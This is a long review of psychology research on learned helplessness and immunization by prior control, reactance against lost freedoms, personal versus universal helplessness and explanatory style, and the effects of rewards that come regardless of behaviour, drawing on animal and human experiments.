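An attempt to repeat and extend this experiment did not reproduce its results. It had seven groups of ten students. Some students could solve all four of the first problems, some could solve two and some could solve none. Scores varied so much that none of the predicted differences was significant, and the pattern of averages did not match the original. The men's results leaned in the expected direction, but each group had only six men.

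Frost, in *IMMUNIZATION AGAINST HUMAN HELPLESSNESS* (1982), tested whether the order of successes and failures also mattered. In two stages of fifty trials each, 110 students tried to stop an unpleasant noise by pressing a button. In the first stage, the button worked every time for one group. For five other groups it worked on half the trials, in different orders, and on the rest the noise did not depend on what they pressed. The students whose button had always worked became helpless in the second stage and did poorly on anagrams. Frost found that two of the mixed groups were protected, one in which controllable and uncontrollable trials alternated and one in which 25 controllable trials came before 25 uncontrollable ones.

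Frost's explanation comes from a well-known effect in animal learning. An animal that has been rewarded only some of the time keeps responding for longer when rewards stop than one rewarded every time. According to the psychologist John Capaldi, this happens because the animal has learned to carry on after a failure, particularly if failures have often been followed by success. That fits the alternating group well but the other protected group badly, because once those students' button stopped working, it never worked again during the first stage. They may instead have learned to recognise when control had ended. However, the 110 students were split among eleven groups, so one of the two results could also be a fluke.

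Studies of people who were already doing badly found similar results. Nation and Massad reported in 1978 that people who had succeeded on half their trials during treatment for helplessness later persisted longer when they failed than those who had succeeded on all of them. In a 1975 study by Carol Dweck, children who reacted very badly to failure still did worse after failing, even though they had completed training that consisted only of successes.

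The rats were protected even though they could end nearly every shock, perhaps because their task became harder as they improved. In the procedure that both Christianson's and Levy's groups used, a quarter turn of the wheel was enough at first. Each time a rat responded quickly, the requirement rose, up to four full turns, so an effort that had ended one shock might not end the next. Frequent success may therefore fail to protect students only when it requires no further effort from them. None of these experiments directly compared easy with effortful success, so this remains a guess, and the student evidence is too thin to settle on a best proportion of failures.

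### How far the protection reaches

Immunization is well established in male rats. *Neurobiology and systems biology of stress resilience*, a 2024 review, states that an experience of control protects them against various later stressors, even in new settings and after long delays. But the rats in these experiments lose control only briefly. A session of 100 shocks, an average of a minute apart, takes less than two hours, and the test usually follows the next day. The protection can last eight weeks, but these experiments don't show that it would help a rat withstand a loss of control that lasted that long.

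*Controllability affects endocrine response of adolescent male rats to stress*, a 2019 study, examined a longer period of adversity. Adolescent rats received eight sessions of shock over 22 days, either with or without control over it. Both groups had a similar hormone response to the first session, but by the eighth the response was lower in the rats with control. As adults, the rats that had lacked control were more impulsive in their movements and slower to abandon responses that no longer worked. Control evidently still matters when stress is repeated, but the experimenters did not take control away from rats that had become used to having it.

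Two older studies of monkeys come closer to that situation. Jules Masserman frightened monkeys while they were feeding until they became severely disturbed. Those that had earlier learned to operate the feeder gradually began to try the switches again and grew bolder as food reappeared, while monkeys without that training stayed disturbed almost indefinitely. Stroebel's monkeys, by contrast, broke down once he removed the lever that had given them control. Neither study had a yoked group, but the results may have differed because only Masserman's monkeys could regain the control they had lost.

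The usual test of immunization has the same limitation. It ends with a task the subject can master, so persistence succeeds and counts as healthy. The psychologists Camille Wortman and Jack Brehm objected in 1975 that many situations in life are uncontrollable, and that someone trained to persist might suffer more in them than someone who gave up. The immunized dogs kept pressing useless panels, but their behavior doesn't show whether persisting made them feel better or worse. Wortman and Brehm recommended giving people experience of both controllable and uncontrollable situations and teaching them to tell the difference. That would help people stop wasting effort, but it would not give them any control.

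The closest evidence on those who have never had control comes from dogs reared in laboratory cages. Maier and Seligman report that these dogs became lastingly helpless after two sessions of inescapable shock, whereas dogs with an ordinary past took four. This fits the idea that everyday control builds resistance, but cage-reared dogs also lack company, exercise and variety, which might explain the difference. Because the experiment measured how the dogs coped with shock, it doesn't show how they would have fared without control in an otherwise comfortable life.

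## When do people fight a loss of freedom, and when do they give up?

People who lose control don't always become passive. They may try harder, protest, or want what they have lost more than before. In 1966, while the first dog experiments were under way, Jack Brehm published a theory that attributed these reactions to a motive he called reactance.

### What provokes reactance

People react to the loss of a freedom only if they believed they had it and felt able to use it. They react more strongly if they firmly expected to keep it, if it matters to them, if the threat is serious, and if the threat suggests that other freedoms are at risk. Brehm also expected a stronger reaction when nothing else could meet the same need, as when a hungry person loses their only food. Rosenberg, Coulson and colleagues (2026) report in *Don't Tread on Me* that researchers have hardly tested that idea. They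 add that even a favour can provoke reactance if the recipient feels pressure to return it.

Reactance makes a lost freedom more attractive. *Reactance Versus Rationalization* (Laurin, Kay and Fitzsimons, 2012) describes a classic experiment in which Brehm and three colleagues let people choose a record as a gift. People rated a record as much more desirable if they learned that they could not choose it and had to take a different one.

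People may also try to recover the freedom by doing what the rule forbids. When the American drinking age rose from 18 to 21, college students who were now under age drank more. Those who can't break a rule themselves may encourage others to break it, or become hostile to whoever imposed it. Even advice can have a similar effect. In a 1991 study that Rosenberg and colleagues describe, students drank more after a forceful message against alcohol than after a mild one. Researchers have since repeatedly found such effects with other health messages and in marketing.

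This is the best-supported part of the theory, although for decades researchers only inferred reactance from what people did. Brehm himself thought nobody could measure it directly. Newer questionnaires measure it as a mixture of anger and critical thoughts about the message. Attempts to measure reactance as a personality trait have been less successful.

### From effort to giving up

Reactance theory predicts that people will try harder after losing control, whereas learned helplessness theory predicts that they will try less. Camille Wortman and Brehm argued in 1975 that people do both, one after the other. People who expect control first respond to its loss with effort and anger. Further failures lower their expectation of control, and they give up once little of it is left. Hejka (1994), in *The Effects of Stimulus Intensity and Task Complexity on Learned Helplessness*, sets out what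 this model predicts about performance on a new task:

| | After a few failures | After many failures |
|---|---|---|
| **Task seems unimportant** | Unchanged or slightly better | Worse |
| **Task seems important** | Much better | Worst of all |

Roth and Bootzin found early evidence for the first stage in 1974. They gave some students one or two unsolvable problems, then a task in which the picture on a screen sometimes blurred. These students got up to deal with the blurring sooner and more often than other students, especially if they had been given two unsolvable problems. But they were no better at the task itself.

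In *Effects of noncontingent reinforcement on tasks of differing importance*, Roth and Kubal (1975) gave 63 undergraduates different numbers of unsolvable problems and varied how important the task seemed. They found both improvement and helplessness. Three unsolvable problems did the most harm when students thought the task reflected their intelligence or academic potential. The effect of importance after only one problem is less clear, because Hejka's two accounts of it conflict.

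Later experiments found a similar reversal. In a 1989 study by Mario Mikulincer and colleagues, one unsolvable problem improved students' performance on a test of memory and visual search, while four made it worse. But the turning point is hard to locate. Some experimenters found no impairment even after four or six problems. Barber gave students between 5 and 30 trials with a tone they could not control, and found impairment only after 10 trials and after 30. He suggested that people do worse when they run out of simple ideas, recover as they think of more complicated ones, and give up when those fail too. Wortman and Brehm's model doesn't specify how many failures it takes before people give up, which makes it difficult to refute.

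The number of failures may also matter less than what people conclude from them. Trice gave all students the same number of unsolvable trials but spread them over one, two or three types of problem. Students who had failed at more types did worse later, perhaps because people who fail at several things conclude that nothing will work. Tennen and Eller told some students that the problems were getting harder. After three unsolvable problems, these students did at least as well as the comparison groups, while students who failed without this explanation did worse.

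The evidence on importance mostly fits the second stage, in which Wortman and Brehm expected importance to deepen helplessness after prolonged failure. Mikulincer objected that telling students a task measures their intelligence changes how they explain failure, as well as how much they care about it. In his own experiment, he told some students that the results would help reform the education system and others that the experiment was unimportant. After four unsolvable problems, both groups expected less success than students who had been given solvable ones, but only those who thought the experiment was important then did worse than their counterparts. Low expectations alone therefore did not impair performance. Barber and Winefield also found impairment only when the task seemed important. Hejka counts their result against reactance theory, but they had used several unsolvable problems,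 so it fits Wortman and Brehm's prediction.

Prior expectations of control also matter. When Albert and Geller let students succeed on only 20% of trials, those with an internal locus of control did better on the next task than those with an external one. After 80% success, the order reversed. They argued that the internal students still expected some control after repeated failure, and so had a reason to resist losing it.

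People who expect control may also eventually give up more completely. *Reactance and Helplessness Following Exposure to Unsolvable Problems* (Mikulincer, 1988) compared students who usually blamed themselves for bad events with students who usually blamed circumstances. After one unsolvable problem, the self-blamers were more frustrated and hostile than the others and did better on the next task. After four, they felt more incompetent and did worse. This is some of the clearest support for the model, because the same trait was linked to both more resistance after brief failure and more helplessness after repeated failure.

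However, test scores alone can't show whether someone has given up. Wortman and Brehm pointed out that a student who does badly may be angry with the experimenter and refusing to cooperate. Many of these studies reported hostility among students who had lacked control, so some of the apparent helplessness could have been protest.

### Restrictions that seem certain

People may learn that a law or workplace rule is coming without having had a chance to try to stop it and fail. Research on rationalization, the tendency to see unwelcome circumstances in a better light, suggests they will come to approve of the restriction, whereas reactance theory predicts they will resist it. Laurin and colleagues proposed that the outcome depends on how certain the restriction seems.

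In their first experiment, 76 undergraduates read that experts thought lower city speed limits would improve safety. One group read nothing more. Another read that the government had decided to lower the limits and that the law would definitely take effect. The last group read that it would take effect if most officials voted for it, which they probably would. Students told that the change was certain viewed it more favourably than those who had read only the experts' view. Students told that it was only likely viewed it less favourably, though this difference was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.06). Both effects came from students who drove often, and were about equally large among them.

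Students might have assumed that a law certain to take effect was popular and that a disputed law was bad. To rule this out, researchers told 258 Americans in a second experiment about a ban on using a phone while driving, either in the United States or in India. The ban seemed equally popular in both countries, but only the American one would affect the participants. Compared with participants told about the Indian ban, those told about the American ban valued phone use less when the ban was certain and more when it was only likely. A "quite small" chance that officials would reject the ban provoked about as much reactance as a "reasonable" one.

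These experiments were small, with roughly 25 to 32 people in each group, and measured immediate opinions about mild restrictions that nobody had yet lived under. Laurin and colleagues doubt that people would rationalize everything, or that Americans, for example, would readily accept a sudden announcement that the state would arrange all marriages. They also think that people under a lasting regime may rationalize its decisions until they see similar regimes fall, and then become angry.

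A follow-up, *Response to restrictive policies* (Laurin, Kay and colleagues, 2013), found that people reacted favourably to restrictive policies if nothing drew their attention to the restriction, or if they noticed it while mentally busy. Resenting a restriction may therefore take some thought, and approval would then be weak evidence that people had considered the restriction and agreed with it.

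Cognitive dissonance theory, one of the theories behind this work, holds that people change their attitudes to fit what they have done, especially when they feel they chose to do it. But the Association for Psychological Science's *Multilab Replication Challenges Long-held Theories on Cognitive Dissonance* reports that attitudes changed whether or not participants had acted by choice. This casts doubt on one explanation of rationalization, but the replication did not test whether certainty makes people accept restrictions.

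### Restrictions people have lived under

Laurin later studied restrictions that actually took effect. The Association for Psychological Science's *People Rationalize Policies as Soon as They Take Effect* describes three such studies. In San Francisco, people surveyed just after a ban on selling plastic water bottles began viewed it more favourably than people surveyed a week earlier. In Ontario, smokers estimated how much of their smoking they did in places such as parks and restaurant patios. Smokers asked again after a law banned smoking there gave lower estimates than before, but those asked again just before the ban did not. The smokers asked after the ban may have been playing down how much it affected them, although a few days of obeying it could also have influenced their answers.

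In the third study, Americans answered questions twice before Donald Trump's inauguration and once within three days after it. Their attitudes to his presidency became more positive after it began, even among people who had preferred another candidate or disliked his performance at the ceremony. Laurin registered the design and analysis in advance, which makes this the strongest of the three studies. The study does not show whether the shift lasted beyond those few days.

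People can evidently start to accept a change without thinking it permanent, since a city can repeal a ban and a presidential term lasts four years. Laurin and colleagues defined an absolute restriction as complete, certain and permanent, so a restriction that is temporary, hard to enforce or open to repeal is less than absolute. The higher drinking age, for instance, was certain to apply, but students could easily evade it. Almost every real restriction falls short of that definition in some way, so researchers need to classify each one before they see how people react.

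In *Reactance revisited*, Sprengholz, Betsch and Böhm (2021) asked 973 Germans and 1,394 Americans to consider either compulsory COVID-19 vaccination or a shortage of vaccine. Compulsion provoked a stronger reaction in people who did not want the vaccine, and scarcity did so in those who wanted it. The shortage provoked reactance even though nobody was giving an order, so reactance depended on whether the restriction blocked something people wanted to do. In a later study cited by Rosenberg and colleagues, a message calling vaccination mandatory provoked more reactance than one calling it voluntary, but only among people already prone to reactance.

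Sakai, Shimizu and colleagues (2021), in *Psychological Reactance to Mobility Restrictions Due to the COVID-19 Pandemic*, asked 1,000 adults in Tokyo how often they had gone out before and during the restrictions, and how often they wanted to once the pandemic was over. Respondents wanted to go out more than they had before the pandemic, especially for leisure. This fits reactance, but could also be a wish to make up for months of missed outings. Respondents answered all the questions at once, so the study compared remembered habits with hopes.

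*We're all in this together* (2021) found that people who faced financial hardship during the pandemic showed greater reactance to public health regulations. This link was weaker among people who focused on their community.

Few of these studies followed people for long. *New Directions in Reactance Research* (2015) describes a study in which people spent one week trying to eat more fruit and vegetables. The reactance this provoked was just as strong a week later, and it affected their attitudes and behaviour for up to four months. A mild demand can cause lasting resentment, but nobody in that study had permanently lost control over anything important.

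### Telling resignation from endorsement

Anger seems to depend largely on whether people still see a chance of regaining the freedom. Rosenberg and colleagues report that people are more motivated to restore a freedom when doing so looks moderately difficult than when it looks impossible. People who see no chance may despair or come to approve of the restriction, and psychologists know less about what determines which they will do. The students who felt incompetent after four unsolvable problems had tried and failed, whereas those who read about a speed limit had not failed at anything, so they could accept it without thinking less of themselves. People may therefore endorse a restriction more readily if they never fought it than if they fought and lost, but none of these experiments compared the two.

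People who have resigned themselves to a restriction can look the same as people who agree with it, because both comply. *Hospital Patient Behavior* (Taylor, 1979) described this problem in hospitals, where patients give up control over most of daily life. Some become "good" patients, who are quiet and obedient, and others become "bad" patients, who complain and make demands. Taylor argued that some good patients are anxious or depressed and have become helpless, while bad patients are angry at losing freedoms for what they see as no good reason. Either response could damage a patient's health. For example, a helpless patient may not mention a new symptom, and an angry one may refuse treatment. Other quiet patients may be calm because they have accepted their situation, which some psychologists regard as a form of control, called secondary control.

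Taylor based this account on existing research and did not test it. Fogarty and Youngs (2000) ran a field experiment with 101 patients, reported in *Psychological Reactance as a Factor in Patient Noncompliance With Medication Taking*, but neither manipulation had the effect reactance theory predicts. Only correlations supported the theory. Rosenberg and colleagues cite similar evidence that people with depression or bipolar disorder are less likely to take their medication if they are prone to reactance. Such people may resent being told what to do, but they may also have had worse experiences with the drugs or with their doctors.

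## Does it matter whether everyone is helpless or only oneself?

Among Mikulincer's students, those who blamed themselves felt more incompetent after repeated failure than those who blamed circumstances. The original theory of learned helplessness could not explain this, because it considered only whether people expected to have control, not why they thought they lacked it. Abramson, Seligman and Teasdale (1978), in *Learned Helplessness in Humans*, revised the theory to take that reason into account.

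### What the first theory could not explain

In Hiroto's experiment, a student whose button did nothing might conclude that nobody could stop the noise, or that other students could and he couldn't. The original theory of learned helplessness treated these cases alike because he expects to fail in both, but only the second conclusion gives him a reason to think less of himself. The theory therefore couldn't explain low self-esteem, a common symptom of depression, or why depressed people blame themselves for things they believe they cannot affect.

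When asked after an experiment, helpless students rated skill as just as important to the task as other students did. Researchers had assumed that helpless students saw the task as a matter of luck, because these students' estimates of their chances hardly changed with their results. The ratings suggested that this explanation was incomplete. Abramson and colleagues suggest that these students thought the task required skill and that they didn't have it.

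The first theory was also vague about how far helplessness would spread and how long it would last. An accountant who loses his job may only put off his tax return and fail to look for work, or he may also neglect his children and avoid his friends. The theory attributed wider helplessness to similarities between situations, and recovery to forgetting, but mostly after the fact.

### The revised theory

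According to the revised theory, people who find that nothing they do affects an outcome ask themselves why. Their answer influences whether they expect to lack control in future. Those who expect to lack control become passive and slow to notice when an action works.

Abramson and colleagues illustrate universal helplessness with a father whose child has leukaemia, which in their example is incurable. He devotes everything he has to saving the child, nothing helps, and he concludes that nobody could do any better. Their example of personal helplessness is a student who studies endlessly and hires tutors but still fails, and decides that he is stupid. Both eventually stop trying. Three features of the cause each person settles on should determine what happens next:

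| Is the cause... | What this should affect | The student who alone fails | The father of the sick child |
|---|---|---|---|
| internal or external? | Whether self-esteem falls | Internal: he lacks the ability his classmates have, so it falls | External: no parent could cure the disease, so it holds |
| stable or unstable? | How long helplessness lasts | Stable: he will be no cleverer next year | Stable: he expects no cure |
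| global or specific? | How far helplessness spreads | Global: stupidity would affect every subject | Specific: only the disease is beyond him |

A different explanation would change the prediction. If the student decided that he was bad only at mathematics, he would be expected to give up on mathematics but not on history. If he blamed exhaustion, he would be expected to recover after a rest. If the father concluded that nobody can control anything important in life, he would be expected to become passive in general, but still not to blame himself.

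"Internal" has an unusual meaning here. A cause counts as internal if it makes the outcome more likely for a person than for "relevant others", the people they compare themselves with. A struggling graduate student in mathematics takes no comfort in knowing that most people can't do topology, because his fellow students can. By the same reasoning, a limitation in a person's mind counts as external if everyone they compare themselves with shares it.

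Abramson and colleagues argue that a lack of control depresses people only when they also expect something very bad to happen or expect to lose out on something they badly want. They admit that this account is incomplete, because they would each like a million dollars from the journal's editor and have no hope of getting it, but this doesn't depress them. People seem to be saddened by something they can't get only if it is on their minds or seems possible.

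The theory therefore predicts that people who are as helpless as everyone around them will keep their self-esteem but still lose motivation and, if the outcome is bad enough, become depressed. It also explains the effect of telling students afterwards that nobody could have solved the puzzles. This should restore their self-esteem, because it makes the failure universal, but knowing this should not by itself restore effort. Abramson and colleagues think effort recovers because students now blame psychologists who set impossible problems, and don't expect to meet such psychologists outside the laboratory.

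### Does shared failure spare self-esteem?

Abramson reported an experiment in 1977 that fitted the prediction. Students became less motivated and slower to learn both when everyone was helpless and when only they themselves were, but they lost self-esteem only in the second case.

Later tests did not confirm this. In *The effects of the performance and gender of relevant peers*, students compared their results with those of a peer who was secretly working with the experimenter. Students who were alone in lacking control had no lower self-esteem than those whose peer lacked it too. However, the students tended to avoid blaming their failure on themselves or on anything lasting, so many in the first group may not have felt personally helpless.

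*Internal-external attributions and learned helplessness among lower and middle class adults* reports an experiment in which researchers gave some students an internal reason for their failure and others an external one, then measured their self-esteem, mood, anagram scores and persistence with a Rubik's Cube. The groups differed little on any measure. The experiment had 50 women across five conditions, so it could have detected only very large effects.

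Surasky and Fish (1985), in *Cognitive Distortion in Depression*, tested an earlier step in the theory, in which people decide whether a failure is their own fault by comparing themselves with others. They told some students that about 90% of college students passed a number-guessing task, told others that about 10% did, and gave a third group no figure. Depressed students blamed themselves more for failing than other students did, but the pass rates did not affect students' explanations in the way the theory predicted. Each combination of conditions had only eight students, and a single statistic from an experimenter may affect people less than seeing their friends succeed.

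An experiment by Judy Garber and Steven Hollon, published in 1980, is often treated as evidence about the distinction between universal and personal helplessness. As a skilled task went on, depressed people barely changed their predictions of their own success, but they changed their predictions for another person as much as non-depressed people did for themselves. This suggests that they thought others had an ability they lacked. But Abramson and colleagues themselves warn that such changes depend on whether people think a cause is lasting, so the changes don't directly measure beliefs about control. The experiment also examined which kind of helplessness depressed people feel, and didn't test whether people who feel universally helpless keep their self-esteem.

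The claim that helplessness does not lower self-esteem when everyone shares it rests mainly on one experiment and on the plausible idea that people judge themselves by comparison with others.

### Does it spare effort?

The evidence that shared helplessness still reduces effort is somewhat better. It includes Abramson's own experiment and the one in *Learned helplessness, depression, and the attribution of failure*. According to Abramson and colleagues, students in the latter who were not depressed did badly on anagrams afterwards whether they blamed themselves or the problems.

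The depressed students, however, did much better when they blamed the problems. This seems to contradict the theory, since according to the theory, blaming something other than oneself should restore self-esteem but not performance. But "these problems are too hard" is a specific explanation as well as an external one, so students who accept it have no reason to expect trouble with anagrams. Abramson and colleagues acknowledge that past experiments had confused external explanations with specific ones in this way.

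Teasdale's 1978 experiment supports a similar point about recovery. After students failed, he either let them succeed at something or had them recall similar past successes. Both treatments led students to blame themselves less and outside causes more, but only the new success improved their performance.

Carol Dweck's work with schoolchildren also suggests that whether children blame themselves for failure matters little for how hard they try afterwards. Girls of about nine or ten tended to blame failure on lack of ability and did badly on the next task, while boys tended to blame lack of effort and did well. Both groups blamed something about themselves, but a child can decide to try harder next time and can't decide to be cleverer.

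Two experiments from the 1970s, one by Hanusa and Schulz and the other by Wortman and colleagues, found no loss of performance in either personally or universally helpless people. Altmaier, Leary and colleagues (1979) add that participants who blamed their own lack of ability did better than those who blamed the situation. But in both experiments, people who had lacked control but were given no explanation also performed normally. If the procedure didn't make anyone helpless, or the test couldn't detect it, the results provide little evidence about which kind of helplessness is worse. The same problem affects the study of peers, in which helpless students showed no loss of motivation.

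### Explanatory style and depression

Most later research has replaced unsolvable problems with questionnaires that measure explanatory style, the way a person habitually explains good and bad events. According to the revised theory, people who blame bad events on internal, stable and global causes are more prone to depression.

A 1986 meta-analysis by Sweeney and colleagues found that depression correlated at 0.21 with internal explanations of bad events, 0.20 with stable ones and 0.22 with global ones. These correlations can't show whether the explanations cause depression, because depression may itself make people explain events more gloomily. *Relation Between Attributional Style and Subsequent Depressive Symptoms* (Huang, 2015) therefore pooled 52 studies that followed 12,594 people over time. The correlations with later symptoms were similar, at 0.22, 0.23 and 0.28. But among people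 whose symptoms were equally severe at the start, those with an explanatory style one standard deviation more negative later had symptoms only 0.10 standard deviations worse on average. Huang concluded that explanatory style might not be a good target for treatment.

Poor measurement may explain part of this weakness. In one large survey, the standard adult questionnaire's score for internal explanations of bad events had a reliability of only 0.34, where 1 is perfect. Valentine, Pössel and colleagues (2024), in *The relationship between attributional style and symptoms of depression in youth*, pooled 153 studies that measured style and symptoms at the same time. They found a meaningful link, which they think most studies underestimate because of measurement error.

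These studies don't directly test whether shared helplessness is easier to bear. In 55 of the 57 samples in Huang's analysis, participants answered questions about imagined events rather than a real loss of control. The depression scores also mix self-esteem with mood. One analysis of the Beck Depression Inventory, a widely used questionnaire, found that 11 of its 21 items reflect negative attitudes towards oneself. Internal explanations could therefore correlate with the total score even if they affected only self-esteem.

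Studies that separate the dimensions of people's explanations suggest that how broad they think the cause is matters more than whose fault they think it is. After accounting for participants' depression at 18, *Cognitive styles and future depressed mood in early adulthood* found that global explanations contributed uniquely to later low mood. In *Attributional Style as a Predictor of Hopelessness Depression* (2006), people who gave stable and global explanations showed more signs of reduced motivation, such as fatigue and slowed movement.

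But results were weaker among people with a serious illness. *A Longitudinal Examination of the Hopelessness Theory of Depression* followed people with multiple sclerosis, and those with a more negative style had more symptoms of depression up to two years later. The link disappeared once the researchers took earlier depression into account.

### From helplessness to hopelessness

In 1989 Abramson, Gerald Metalsky and Lauren Alloy revised the theory again, proposing that hopelessness directly causes one type of depression. People are hopeless if they expect that bad things will happen, or that good things won't, and that they can do nothing about it. Helplessness is the second expectation alone. Someone with a negative explanatory style is vulnerable, but becomes hopeless only when something bad happens.

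The new theory gave less weight to how people explain events. Attributing an event to stable and global causes still contributed to hopelessness, particularly when the event was important, but so did the consequences people expected and what they thought the event revealed about them. The theory no longer gave internal causes a separate role. People's views of their own worth still mattered, but a father who knew that his child's illness was nobody's fault could be as hopeless as one who blamed himself.

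The review *The Hopelessness Theory of Depression* (2015) found consistent support for several major parts of that theory. *Reciprocal developmental pathways between future-related thinking and symptoms of adolescent depression* (2024) pooled 22 studies of 10,682 young people and found that a negative view of the future predicted later depression, with a correlation of 0.27. Neither compared people who thought only their own future was bleak with people who thought everyone's was.

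### Is it a comfort that others are powerless too?

Two of the experiments on personal and universal helplessness suggest that helplessness affects mood less when others share it. In the experiment by Wortman and colleagues, personally helpless people were more distressed than universally helpless ones. In the study of peers, students who alone lacked control were more depressed afterwards than both a control group and students whose peer also lacked control. Students who shared their helplessness were not more depressed than the control group. The original prediction may therefore overstate the effect of shared helplessness on mood, at least when little is at stake.

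But these results don't show that knowing others were helpless too consoled anyone. Seeing a peer succeed may have hurt the first group, while the second group escaped that comparison. The students also lost nothing important. The revised theory predicts severe sadness when people cannot prevent a terrible outcome. Nobody has tested whether a parent in the father's position suffers less for knowing that other parents are equally powerless.

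*Control-Related Beliefs and Self-Reported Depressive Symptoms in Late Childhood* (Weisz, Sweeney and colleagues, 1993) gives some reason to doubt that an external cause protects mood. Earlier studies of children in mental health clinics had linked depression to feeling incompetent but not to believing that outcomes were beyond control. Weisz and colleagues used better measures in a general sample of children and found that both beliefs were strongly related to depressive symptoms. Believing that outcomes are beyond control is close to universal helplessness. However, depression may have caused that belief.

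Blaming oneself can even have advantages. Altmaier and colleagues cite a 1977 study by Bulman and Wortman in which patients recovering from severe accidents coped better if they held themselves responsible. These patients may have felt able to prevent another accident, a reassurance that blaming chance does not offer.

Personal helplessness is also sometimes easier to remedy, because training can supply a missing skill. When the outcome is unattainable, Abramson and colleagues suggest helping people find other goals, want the outcome less, or accept that they won't get it.

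## Do good things that come regardless of what one does make one passive?

People can also lack control over good things, such as meals that arrive on schedule or praise that follows any answer. The two theories of helplessness make different predictions about these noncontingent rewards. If animals become passive because they learn that nothing they do matters, food that arrives whatever they do should make them passive too. Maier and Seligman now think passivity is the brain's response to prolonged harm, in which case such food should not cause it.

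Rewards that come regardless of what one does might slow learning, reduce effort or lower mood, and any of these could happen without the others. Experimenters have found some evidence of slower learning, although the effect is often small or brief. They have found little evidence that such rewards make animals or people less willing to work, and they have hardly studied how the rewards affect adults' mood.

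### Learned laziness in pigeons

Engberg, Hansen, Welker and Thomas published the best-known experiment in 1972. As Maier and Seligman describe it, one group of pigeons learned to press a treadle for food, a second received food whatever it did, and a third got only brief practice at eating from the dispenser. All three then went through autoshaping, in which a disc on the wall lights up briefly and food follows whether or not the bird pecks the disc. Pigeons normally start pecking it anyway. The birds that had worked the treadle started pecking soonest, and those that had received free food started last. Engberg and colleagues suggested that the birds given free food had learned to be lazy.

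Gamzu, Williams and Schwartz raised two objections in 1973. First, pigeons in autoshaping peck mainly because the light signals food, much as Pavlov's dogs salivated at a signal, so a slow start doesn't show that a bird has failed to notice what its actions achieve. Second, the birds might have learned habits that got in the way of pecking. Those given free food had probably learned to stand by the grain hopper, which was still there during the test. The other birds had learned to press a treadle, but the experimenters had removed it.

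*Effects Of Treadle Training On Autoshaped Keypecking* (Schwartz, Reisberg and Vollmeck, 1974) tested the second objection by leaving the treadle in place for some of the birds trained on it. Earlier experience made very little difference to how quickly the pigeons learned to peck, but it did affect how much they pecked in the end. The free-food birds pecked less than untrained birds, and so did the treadle-trained birds that still had a treadle, but treadle-trained birds without one did not. This suggests that the first experiment's "industrious" pigeons pecked readily because they had nothing else to do.

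Robert Welker, one of the original experimenters, then designed a test that met both objections. He trained the working group to peck a disc and left the disc in place during the test, when pressing a treadle was the only way to get food. *Acquisition of a free-operant-appetitive response in pigeons* (Welker, 1976) reports that free grain still slowed learning, and did so more when the bird had to press three times than when one press was enough. But the slowing lasted only a few trials, a much weaker effect than in the dogs that never escaped.

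### Do rats learn more slowly after free food?

Experiments with rats have had conflicting results. Job (1987), in *Learned helplessness in an appetitive discrete-trial T-maze discrimination test*, lists some in which free food impaired later learning, one in which it made no difference and several in which it helped. Job suspected that the result depended on what experimenters measured. Free food might make rats slower to learn which choice is rewarded without making them run more slowly.

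Job divided 40 hungry rats into four groups. Over seven sessions, one group earned 980 food pellets by pressing a bar, while a second group, yoked to the first, received the same pellets regardless of what it did. A third group found each session's pellets already waiting in the cup, and a fourth got extra food in the home cage. All the rats then had to learn to alternate left and right turns in a T-shaped maze. To avoid influencing the results, Job had a colleague re-mark the rats so that he didn't know which group each came from.

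| How the rats had received the food | Mean trials needed to learn the maze |
|---|---|
| Earned by pressing a bar | 41.2 |
| Extra food in the home cage | 52.9 |
| All at once at the start of the session | 58.6 |
| Yoked, whatever they did | 65.2 |

The yoked rats learned more slowly than those that had earned their food and those that had stayed in their home cages, but they ran just as fast. So neither sluggishness nor a habit of waiting by the food cup can explain their slower learning.

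However, the yoked rats did not differ reliably from those that had found all their food waiting. Job argued that this third group had also lacked control, though less often. Alternatively, just eating unearned pellets in the box may have done some of the damage, and their uncontrollable timing may have added little. With ten rats in each group, the experiment was too small to distinguish the two explanations.

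The yoked rats needed 24 more trials than the rats that had earned their food, but only 12 more than the rats that had stayed at home, so part of the 24-trial gap may come from a benefit of earning food. That benefit was not statistically significant in Job's experiment, but *Learned Industriousness* (Eisenberger, 1992) cites several other experiments in which animals and people who had earned rewards later learned a slow, difficult task better than those who had not.

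In a later experiment, Job found that free food impaired rats only if the device they later had to operate had been in the cage while the food was arriving. These rats may have learned that this particular device was useless, which was true at the time, and been slow to discover that it had started to work. But this can't explain every result. The rats in the 1987 experiment had never seen the maze before, and Goodkin found in 1976 that free food even slowed rats' learning to escape shock.

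### What happens when people succeed whatever they do?

In experiments on people, the reward is usually success. Maier and Seligman treated unsolvable puzzles as uncontrollable reward, but students given those puzzles also failed. A fairer test would let people succeed every time, whatever they did.

In *Learned Helplessness* (1975), Benson and Kennelly describe an experiment in which they told students that they were right after every attempt at problems that had no solution. They concluded that this did not make students helpless, whereas uncontrollable failure did. In the 1976 version, the students who were always told they were right rated the task as no more controllable than those who failed did. On a later set of anagrams, they did worse than students who had solved real problems but better than those who had failed, although only one of the three performance measures showed significant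 differences.

Griffith pointed out in 1977 that the comparison was uneven, because one group received only positive feedback while the other received a mixture. He gave two groups the same mixture of feedback as they worked, then told one group that its final solutions were right and the other that they were wrong. Both groups later did worse than students who had worked on solvable problems. Tiggemann (1981), in *Noncontingent Success versus Noncontingent Failure and Learned Helplessness*, found a similar result with 40 students and a harmless buzzer. Students whose earlier success or failure had not depended on what they did were later slower to stop the buzzer and more often failed to stop it.

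Unearned success may still do less harm than unearned failure. Koller and Kaplan found in 1978 that both impaired students' performance, but failure impaired it more. They suggested that someone who keeps failing runs out of ideas to try, while someone who keeps succeeding still has plenty left.

The effect may also have little to do with control. Oakes and Curtis argued in 1982 that praise given regardless of the answer soon sounds meaningless or even ludicrous. Students can check their answers against the rules, notice that the experimenter is behaving oddly, and become annoyed or distracted. Those who don't notice have been told that wrong answers are right, and may take a false rule into the next task. In either case the feedback misleads students about their performance. A free meal doesn't do that, so these experiments are a better guide to the effects of empty praise than to the effects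 of gifts.

It is also hard to give people success that they recognise as uncontrollable, since they tend to mistake frequent success for control. Tennen, Gillen and Drum suggested in 1982 that people may enjoy uncontrollable success only while they believe they caused it. That seems too strong for good things in general, since people enjoy good weather without thinking they caused it. It is more plausible for success at a task, where part of the pleasure comes from having done something well.

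### Do animals stop working when food is free?

Learning slowly is different from being unwilling to work, and animals often work when they don't have to. *Animals respond for food in the presence of free food* (Neuringer, 1969) found that pigeons pecked a disc for grain while identical grain was freely available, and that rats pressed a lever for pellets with free pellets beside them. Psychologists call this contrafreeloading. Neuringer concluded that producing food can be its own reward. If so, free food would not remove an animal's reason to act.

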